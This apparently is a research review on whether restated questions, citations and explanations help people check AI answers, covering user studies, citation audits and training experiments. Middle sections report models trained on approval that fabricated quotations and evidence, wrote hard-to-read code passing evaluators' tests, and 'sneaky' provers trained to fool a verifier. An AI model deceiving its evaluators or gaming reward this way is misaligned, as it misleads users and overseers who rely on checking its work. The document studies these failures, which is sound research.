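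Repetition over several turns may have a similar effect. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions, then asked them to try again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step". In 44 of 47 cases, people gave the same answer the second time. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason people gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. That can be a good reason if the model works out its answer afresh each time, but it's a weak one if the model is repeating what it said earlier in the conversation.

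### Steps that repeat their own context

The closest test of restatement is by Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. He wanted people to be able to check each step of a solution without remembering the others. The model first lists the facts and the question from the original problem. Each later step then states its goal, repeats the premises it relies on and gives an intermediate result. This uses question restatement at the start and redundancy throughout, and the responses are about three times as long as ordinary ones. (Some of the extra length is formatting code that users don't see.)

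In the ticket example, the second step might read, "The goal is to find the cost of four tickets. Each ticket costs £12 after the discount, so four cost £48." A reader could check that calculation without looking at the first step.

Schröppel had 80 people each check four school mathematics solutions, two right and two wrong, and correct any mistakes they found. One group of 37 saw the self-contained steps, and the other 43 people saw ordinary working.

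| | Self-contained steps | Ordinary working |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, from 1 to 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Mistakes successfully corrected | 36% | 60% |

People found the longer format, with self-contained steps, significantly easier to use and more useful than ordinary working, but they did no better at checking. They scored lower on both measures of performance, though neither difference was statistically significant. The correction rate covers only people who recognized at least one mistake, who made up 13 of the 37 with self-contained steps (35%) and 24 of the 43 with ordinary working (56%). The difference between those percentages falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

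This is consistent with restatement making answers look easier to check without making them so, but the evidence is thin. The groups were small, and the self-contained format also came with visually separate steps and clickable links between them. Any of these features might have helped or hurt. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have offset the benefits of the structure. His results still give developers good reason not to rely on users' ratings, because the ratings and the checking scores moved in opposite directions.

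### What helped people catch wrong answers

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources were the only addition that made people accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 78.2% with a bare answer to 68.2% with sources. Much of that drop probably came from people who opened the links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none, though people who open links may also be more careful in general. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source.

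In the earlier observations of ChatGPT users, one question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant at first accepted its answer, but then checked a source, saw the error and corrected it. Restating the question would not have helped, because the question never mentioned the size of the board.

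The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong, so anyone who opened them had a fair chance of finding the error. Misleading citations would make errors much harder to find.

People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). One of Theta's explanations, for example, said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. Si and colleagues found that self-contradiction was the most common reason people rejected wrong explanations from ChatGPT, at 40.7%.

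This favors answers that show their working, because readers can't catch a bare answer contradicting itself. But the working has to be specific. The population figures in the South America explanation exposed its error, and repeating the question would not have supplied them. Most people also miss such clues, since seven in ten still accepted an answer that contradicted itself.

When Si and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side, agreement with its wrong verdicts fell from 65% to 44%, but agreement with its right ones also fell, from 87% to 73%. People's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones hardly changed. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. In its argument for the claim, ChatGPT repeated that he ranked third, and in its argument against, it wrote that he ranked fifth, so readers had to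 guess which number it had made up.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* also measured each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. This confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78, where guessing gives 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. When the researchers kept only the trials in which the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer, people told right answers from wrong ones better. A short phrase that reflects how likely an answer is to be right can therefore help readers more than a much longer explanation unrelated to that likelihood.

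### Displays that make people work through the steps

The largest improvement in finding errors came in a test of interactive displays. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 undergraduates solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats. One was ordinary text. The other three were interactive and presented the same reasoning as highlighted text, lines of simple code, or a diagram with arrows between the steps. All three kept the problem and a short summary of its numbers on the left of the screen, used matching colors for each quantity, and had buttons for moving through the solution.

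| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions that each student saw were wrong. The first column therefore mostly measures willingness to reject, and a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, which is better than any of the groups. The second column is more convincing. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who guessed which one was wrong would usually have missed. Students using the interactive formats were also slightly faster on average, though not significantly so. (Zhou and colleagues report an identical test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which must be a mistake for at least two of the three, but their separate comparisons between formats also favor the interactive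 ones on the first two.)

The summary of the problem restates the question, and most students rated it neutrally or positively. But every interactive format included it, along with the colors and the split screen, so the experiment can't show whether the summary itself helped anyone find an error.

Two small studies suggest that people want to inspect a model's reasoning. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), Pang, Li and colleagues turned a model's reasoning into a hierarchy of topics that users could edit. Their 16 participants could quickly spot and interrupt mistaken reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who were not typical of AI users, and eight said they sometimes or often reviewed the models' reasoning.

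Colored links seem to have helped students find errors in this experiment, although they made students miss errors in the study of highlighted chains of thought. The two tasks differed. Zhou and colleagues set no time limit for each solution, and almost every solution their students saw was wrong, which may have made the students suspicious. They also required anyone who rejected a solution to name the faulty step, whereas students in the other study could glance at the matching colors, press a button and move on.

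If having to name a step made the difference, changing what readers have to do may improve checking. A company could ask its raters to point to the first wrong step in an answer before they score it. Researchers could test this by giving the same highlighted answers, half of them wrong, to one group that only accepts or rejects them and another that must also locate any error.

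## Citations: references whose support can be scored

A citation is an explicit reference to a source outside the conversation, usually a web page. Citations allow a cleaner test than restatement does, because an auditor can read the source to judge whether it supports the claim, while votes and trust ratings separately measure whether readers like seeing it. If readers like citations because they help with checking, citations that support their claims should earn more votes than citations that don't.

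A restated question or a colored link back to the question can't be scored the way a citation can, because either can match the question perfectly even when the answer is wrong.

### Two measures of support

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined the two usual measures of citation support. Both require dividing an answer into statements (in practice, sentences) and having a person read the cited pages.

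Citation recall is the share of factual statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{fully supported statements}}{\text{factual statements}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{T_{\text{full}} + T_{\text{part}}}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of citations, and $T_{\text{full}}$ is the number that support their whole statement. $T_{\text{part}}$ is the number that support only part of their statement but together with its other citations support all of it. For example, if the statement is "Cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol" and it cites one page that supports only the first half and another that supports only the second, both citations count toward $T_{\text{part}}$.

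Suppose an answer about a railcard has three sentences and three citations. "The railcard takes a third off every ticket" has two citations, both to pages that give the discount. "It costs £35 a year" has one, to a page about the railcard that doesn't mention the price. "Children travel free with it" has none. Recall is 33%, because one of the three statements is supported, and precision is 67%, because two of the three citations support the statement they're attached to.

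An answer needs to do well on both recall and precision. Liu and colleagues point out that a system could get high recall by citing every page on the internet after each sentence, but its precision would be very low. An answer with ten claims and a single good citation has perfect precision but a recall of 10%.

Both measures show whether a reader who follows the link will find what the answer led her to expect. They don't show whether the claim is true, because the cited page can be wrong, or can lack a claim that is true.

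### What voters rewarded

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries over seven weeks in spring 2025. Their site compared 13 models and works like Chatbot Arena, except that the models can search the web.

Miroyan and colleagues estimated what voters rewarded by adding normalized differences between the two answers, such as the difference in citation count, to the Bradley-Terry model. Each feature's weight $\beta$ shows how strongly having more of that feature than the other answer was associated with winning votes.

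For about 780 conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into pairs of a claim and its citation, read the cited page, and labeled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The last column in the table shows how often an answer that is one unit ahead on a given feature would beat an answer from an equally strong model.

| Feature | Weight $\beta$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
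| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims with a supporting citation | 0.285 | 57% |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.273 | 57% |
| Claims with a contradicting citation | Not significant | – |

Irrelevant citations increased voters' preference for an answer almost exactly as much as supporting ones did. These estimates already include the effect of any checking the voters did, so checking removed almost none of the advantage an irrelevant citation gave. This is the best direct evidence that voters reward answers for looking checkable.

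This is still only a correlation, as Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge. An answer with more pairs of claims and citations also makes more claims, so voters may have been rewarding the extra information. With some of the "irrelevant" citations, the answer went only slightly beyond what the source contained, which a voter could reasonably forgive. Contradicting citations earned no significant reward, perhaps because voters noticed some of them or because there were too few to measure an effect.

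Votes also varied with the sites cited. With the number of citations held constant, citing technical sites such as Stack Overflow was associated with slightly more votes (a weight of 0.073) and citing Wikipedia with slightly fewer (−0.071). Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad, or too old for questions about current events. A voter might judge a source by its name, but she can't tell from the name whether the page contains the claim.

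In a separate comparison on the ordinary Chatbot Arena, Miroyan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search against the same model without it, hiding the citations so that they wouldn't influence votes. The version with search won 143 votes and lost 156, with 245 ties, so voters showed no clear preference. The researchers didn't show the same answers to other voters with the citations visible, which would have measured how much the citations alone affected votes.

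### Adding citations to the same answer

Experiments can separate the effect of citations from the effect of content. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were cut to three sentences. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were either the top Google results for the answer or random links from other participants' questions.

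Average trust ratings were 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one citation and 8.17 for those with five. Only the increase from the first citation was significant.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their regression supports this only weakly. A valid citation raised trust by 0.39 points and a random one by 0.27 less, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 over no citation. Judging by the group sizes, the standard error on that gain is around 0.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

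It's also hard to see how random citations could have lowered trust by 0.27. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.77%. In the other answers, random and valid citations looked identical. If the checked answers alone caused the drop, trust in them would have had to fall by almost 3 points, but checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. The difference may just reflect which people were in which group, since the analysis treats one person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people. The comparison between some citations and none is more informative.

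Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger and cleaner test of bad references, with 4,927 participants representative of US adults. They used real answers to nine questions, on topics such as gun control and adult vaccines, from Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries at the top of many search pages. Some participants saw an answer without reference links, and others saw it with links, some valid and some invented, broken or otherwise invalid.

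Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, whether or not the links were valid. An equal increase in trust for good and bad references looks like a change in acceptance bias rather than in discrimination, although Li and Aral measured trust on a rating scale and didn't ask people to accept or reject anything.

Sources helped people reject wrong answers in the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, where most of the sources were accurate. Links can therefore make people trust an answer more and also help the few who follow them. Which effect matters more depends on how often the sources are good and how often people check them.

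### How often the sources hold up

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Audits of AI systems have mostly dealt with the first two.

Liu and colleagues ran the first large audit in early 2023. They put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations. 34 trained annotators rated how useful each answer seemed, then read the cited pages and scored how well they supported the answer.

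| System | Recall | Precision | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The system with the least accurate citations was rated the most useful, and the one with the most accurate citations the least useful. The correlation between citation accuracy and usefulness was −0.96, but it comes from only four systems, whose usefulness ratings differed by less than a third of a point. Liu and colleagues think this happens because systems copy text from the pages they cite. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, which the cited pages fully supported but which didn't answer the question.

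Annotators liked YouChat's answers best even though it often gave no citations for its statements, which also complicates the findings from Search Arena. Citations seem to be one of several things that people like in an answer.

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a tool called SourceCheckup and ran it on 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers lacked full support from their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

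The last two figures imply that unsupported statements are concentrated in some answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. A reader with little time who finds that an answer's first citation is bad therefore has a reason to distrust the rest.

The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) tested whether chatbots can find the source of a quotation. The researchers gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of these excerpts brought up the original in the first three results. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. In 200 queries, Grok 3 gave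 154 citations that led to error pages. Because the study only tested tracing quotations, its error rates don't measure how often a citation in a normal answer supports its claim.

Systems that search more seem to invent fewer sources. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), ChatGPT Deep Research, which searches for several minutes before writing a report, made up no references, and 78% of its references were correct in every detail. But a correct reference can still fail to support the sentence that cites it.

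Several newer audits check whether cited sources support the claims they accompany. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, scored search engines and deep-research systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results on two benchmarks of 100 research tasks each, DRBench and DRACO. DRACO's tasks come from real Perplexity users. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked claims in Google's summaries, and a survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), reports that study's overall result for 98,020 claims.

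| Audit | What it scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Accuracy of citations | 40–80%, depending on the system |
| DRBench | Whether the cited page supports the claim | 78% (OpenAI Deep Research) to 94% (Claude with search) |
| DRACO | Quality of citations | 65% for the best system |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Whether the cited pages support the claim | About 89% sufficiently supported |

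These numbers are mostly higher than in 2023, but they don't form a trend because each audit used a different standard. In the audit of AI Overviews, a model compared each claim with all the sources the summary cited, not just the one next to the claim. It also had a label for claims that the sources supported only in broader terms, separate from the labels for claims they contradicted or omitted. This is more lenient than citation precision, which fails a citation if the support is on a page other than the one cited for that claim. Many of these audits also tested products that companies have since replaced, so the best current systems may do better.

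Even at 89%, an answer with ten claims would contain about one without proper support. The reader doesn't know which one it is.

### One claim, two sources, six minutes

An example from Liu and colleagues shows what checking a citation involves. A user asks about the latest discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope, and the answer includes the claim "Webb has captured the first direct image of an exoplanet", meaning a planet that orbits another star. The same sentence also mentions the Pillars of Creation, a formation of gas and dust, and ends with two citations.

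The first citation leads to a real NASA page with the headline "NASA's Webb Confirms Its First Exoplanet", but the page is about researchers using Webb to confirm that a planet exists, not to photograph one. A reader in a hurry would probably be satisfied with the headline, because the site is authoritative, the telescope is right, and the words "first exoplanet" appear.

A reader who notices the difference still has to check that the image isn't mentioned further down. Suppose the page has 720 words and she reads 240 a minute. If the page contained the claim, she would find it halfway through on average, after a minute and a half. Because it doesn't, she has to read to the end, which takes three minutes. Searching the page for "image" would be faster but would probably also turn up photo captions.

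She isn't finished, because the claim might come from the second source. That is a CNN page about the Pillars of Creation, which supports the other half of the sentence. If it is equally long, she has now spent six minutes establishing that neither page backs up ten words of the answer. She also hasn't yet learned whether the claim is true. (It isn't. Astronomers took the first direct image of an exoplanet in 2004, from the ground.)

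*Synthetic Sources* (2026) collected 2,848 answers from four AI search engines, and those with citations had nine on average, which would take 27 minutes to read at three minutes a source. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental-health questions, AI search products averaged 14 citations, or 42 minutes. These times depend on assumptions about reading speed and page length, and practiced readers are faster. Liu and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes for an entire answer, including the ratings. Checking took longer in *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, where researchers spent between 10 minutes and an hour per review evaluating and fact-checking AI answers to the review's background questions, mostly without citations to help them.

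Errors of this kind may be harder to spot than invented ones. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) traced numbers in papers written by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. Of 53 numbers without proper support, 47 were real values from the wrong place, such as a different experiment or metric. The other six were not in the files. If web citations fail in a similar way, a reader who searches the source for the number may well find it and wrongly conclude that the source supports the claim.

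### Who opens the links

Citations could still deter unsupported claims even if most readers never open them, because anyone who does can see when the source doesn't support the claim. Without a citation, a skeptic has nowhere to start checking. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues for designing research agents along these lines, with each key claim linked to specific evidence and checking made easy enough to do at scale.

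How well citations work for ordinary readers depends on how often they look at the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on this. The researchers, from the Pew Research Center, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of the 68,879 Google searches produced an AI Overview.

| | With an AI Overview | Without one |
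|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% of visits | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People clicked a cited source in about one visit in a hundred. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three links in each overview and collected the overviews in April, by which time some may have changed. Someone who wants a shop's opening hours also has little reason to check the answer, so not every missing click is a missed check. People clicked ordinary results less often when an overview appeared, even after the researchers adjusted for the type of query and for differences between people, but they can't say that the overviews caused this.

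People check citations more often when they know that someone is studying their judgments. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of those who saw citations hovered over at least one, which revealed only the page's address. Even so, most participants in the Theta experiment never opened a source.

If only 1% of readers open a source, that might be enough when many people see the same answer. The chance that at least one of $n$ readers opens a source is $1 - 0.99^n$, which passes 50% at 69 readers and 95% at 299. If only one of nine citations is bad and readers choose among them at random, it takes about 620 readers for an even chance that somebody opens the bad one. A popular AI Overview easily reaches that many people. But a chatbot usually writes an answer for one person, and if she doesn't open the sources, nobody will. A reader who finds a bad citation helps the others only if she reports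 it and the company acts.

People may also not check the answers that most need it. In Ding and colleagues' data, people checked citations more often for answers they trusted less, though checking might have lowered their trust. If doubt prompts checking, a plausible claim with a respectable source, like the one about Webb, will tend to go unchecked. Li and Aral report that people with more trust in AI search clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results, so a click doesn't always mean scrutiny.

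People may also judge a source by its name. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (2026), doctors told interviewers that checking a model's references gave them a sense of security. Part of what they checked was whether the source was reliable and what methods it used. These checks are sensible, but a doctor who makes only these checks can approve an excellent journal article that doesn't contain the claim.

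The reply works much better for auditors than for readers. An auditor doesn't need to open every link or rely on anyone else to do it. If a quarter of a system's citations fail, a random sample of 200 will usually put the rate within about six percentage points of the truth, and checking the sample at three minutes per citation takes ten hours. Software can do most of this work for far less money, as it did for Wu and colleagues, although somebody then has to check the software's judgments. None of the figures for support in this section would exist without citations. Some links can't be checked, however. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes an audit in which researchers couldn't retrieve text from 27.1% of the cited addresses because the pages were inaccessible, had disappeared or weren't text.

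An audit gives a reader the odds that a typical claim is supported, but she still has to open the source to check a particular one. Developers could make this much faster by showing the sentence that is supposed to support the claim, instead of linking to a whole page. Reading a 30-word passage takes about eight seconds, compared with three minutes for the page. Software can also confirm that the passage appears word for word on the page, so the reader only has to judge whether it supports the claim. For the telescope answer, she would see a sentence about confirming a planet next to a claim about photographing one.

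## Training on approval and training on checkability

Checking experiments and audits measure existing answers, but training on a preference changes the answers a model writes. Researchers have tried three training signals relevant to restatement: approval from raters or from a model of their preferences, the verdict of a small checker trained against deliberate deception, and a checklist that a grader marks.

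### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training, makes wrong answers harder to catch. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters, small even then, on two tasks.

In the first task, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take about 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

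Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions. The "general" one was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and the "task-specific" one on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
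|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness hardly improved, and it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward.

These changes are enough to work out where the extra approval came from. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, $a$ the share that are right and accepted, and $b$ the share that are wrong and accepted. Approval is $a + b$, and the error rate is $(p - a) + b$. Their sum is $p + 2b$, so with the general reward

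$$\Delta b = \frac{9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8}{2} = 9.3$$

Wrong answers therefore account for 9.3 of the 9.4 points of extra approval. In the study of highlighted answers, by contrast, readers also accepted more of the right answers. The evaluators here became worse at telling right from wrong, but not for lack of effort. They used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

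### What changed in the answers

One question was about the effect of redirecting funds toward open-access journals. Before training, the model supported a wrong answer with a loose argument that publishers would save money. After training, it supported the same answer with what looked like quotations, including a figure of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated.

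An invented quotation has the form of an explicit reference, so training also changed the model's explicit references. The untrained model invented evidence too, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Training made the references more convincing but no more reliable.

The arguments also became more consistent. In one case, the untrained model's argument started by supporting answer A and ended by supporting B, and the evaluator noticed. The trained model's arguments supported its wrong answers throughout. This consistency removes one of the clues that helped people reject wrong explanations in the checking experiments.

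The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code ran tests instead, which the trained model's programs tended to pass. One of these programs passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

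Wen and colleagues didn't count how often answers restated the question or repeated themselves, so it is plausible but unproven that restatement helped make the arguments persuasive. The programming result shows that approval can also rise when answers become harder to inspect.

### A more accurate reward, and a failed replication

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness alone, which a model earned by choosing the right answer or writing a program that passed every test. Evaluators then checked answers to 160 of the original problems. Correctness rose, and acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had under the other rewards.

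For the questions, part of this happened because evaluators accepted answers less often overall. The reward did not encourage good arguments, so the arguments were unconvincing and evaluators often chose "I'm not sure", which counted as a rejection. The programming result is more encouraging, because the students became more confident and better calibrated.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the main results. The code shows that the reward models were never given the passage, so they could score how an argument sounded but not whether the passage supported it. The model in training was given only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, and GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of these fragments as not containing enough to answer the questions. When Chandna and colleagues reran the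 original experiment, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. With the general reward model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from seeing the full passage.

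This fits the earlier formula for raters who check, in which the reward for being right is proportional to $H - F$. A reward model without the passage accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so $H - F$ is zero and only persuasion increases the reward. When the reward model has the passage, being right can increase the reward too.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that they deliberately limited the information because real raters can't read long sources either. That is a fair reason to hide the passage from the reward model, since few raters or readers open sources, but a poor reason to hide most of it from the model that has to answer, which no developer would want to do. So the sizes in the table are a bad guide to the effects of competent preference training.

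Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, test the task-specific reward, or retrain the programming model. They did find that the programming model's setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. This leaves the narrower finding that, when whoever gives the reward can't see the evidence, training can produce convincing references to evidence that doesn't exist.

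### Training against a checker

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained for checkability more directly. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger model, the prover, writes solutions. The smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power behind it. Each round has three steps:

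1. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning, with an instruction to be either helpful or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
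3. Solutions from both roles join the examples for the next round's verifier.

The sneaky prover is the main difference from training on approval. If the verifier starts to score solutions higher when they restate the question, the sneaky prover can restate it too. The next verifier then trains on wrong solutions that restate the question. Restatement no longer predicts correctness in those examples, so the verifier has to rely on other features.

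For example, a later round produced a wrong solution to a problem in which Tom and Jerry split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution repeats each condition correctly, several of them after "We know that", but it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raises the number of gallons from three to four and each person's share from $75 to $100. The verifier gave the solution a high score. A reader can find the error by checking the written division, but the restated conditions don't help.

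The method can fail if the two roles develop different styles, because the verifier can then tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones by their wording, without learning anything about correctness. With one version of the reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout training, and the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool.

### Did people check better?

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds per solution. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so accepting everything would score 50%, and a rise in accuracy can't come from leniency alone.

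Kirchner and colleagues first rewarded a prover only for correct answers. It solved the most problems, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of working each problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors became slower and less accurate at checking them. A reward for correctness alone doesn't keep answers checkable, which complicates the lesson from Wen and colleagues' more accurate reward.

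With the prover-verifier method, contractors checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, they did about as well as with solutions written before any of this training, and the model solved considerably more problems. Correctness training alone, by contrast, made solutions harder to check.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They acknowledge that the comparison may exaggerate the tax, because their prover had to work out its solutions in the same text that people would check.

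They also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, whether or not the solution was right, while still retraining the verifier each round. This amounts to training on approval with a rater who learns from experience. The verifier became harder to fool, but people did not get significantly better at checking the solutions. That result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

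### When the checker is too weak

The clearest case of training that produced restatement comes from a prover trained against a verifier with only a ten-thousandth of its computing power. One problem says that Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. The prover's solution opens with sentence after sentence about defining "useful concepts" and "useful notations". It then correctly repeats that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, multiplies 3 by 5 to get 190, and concludes that somebody paid 385 dollars.

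This solution restates the question and includes redundant text, neither of which has anything to do with the answer. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that such a small verifier can't check solutions, although they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. A rater in a hurry may likewise recognize the look of a solution more easily than its correctness.

Larger verifiers resisted attack better. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack them in three ways. After the first round, none of the attacks succeeded, within the training time allowed, against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Two of the three worked against one with a thousandth until the fifth round. But a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

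Surviving three attacks doesn't establish full soundness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) stresses that soundness must hold against every possible prover, whereas a model's ability to convince the verifier is an average over a set of problems. It also points out that people may misjudge a check even when it is laid out for them. A good average from 75 contractors therefore doesn't put an upper limit on how often a new kind of wrong answer would fool them.

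Kim and Lee hoped to avoid the legibility tax by leaving the rewriting to a second model, the translator. In theory, the stable outcomes of their version of the game are translators that are faithful to the solution and checkable. In their experiments, training was stable and the system stayed as accurate as before. They describe the gain in legibility only qualitatively and leave a study with human checkers to future work. A translator could also be prone to restating the question, since its whole job is presentation.

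### Ticking off a list

Many questions, such as those asking for medical advice or a scientific explanation, have no answer key. For these, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of points a good response should contain. A grader, usually another language model, checks the response for each point, and the reward is the weighted share of points it contains.

A hypothetical rubric for the train ticket question might give 2 points for saying that the discount covers every ticket, 1 point for stating the price of one discounted ticket, and 3 points for the right total.

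| Answer | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| £48. | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| £66. | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |
| The railcard takes a third off every ticket, so you will pay £66. | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |
| The railcard takes a third off every ticket, which makes one ticket £12. You will pay £66. | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

The bare answer "£48" makes sense only if the discount covers all four tickets, and a person would infer that. But the rubric's criterion is whether the answer "says" so, and it doesn't. A wrong answer that copies the condition and works out one fare gets the same score as a right answer that states neither.

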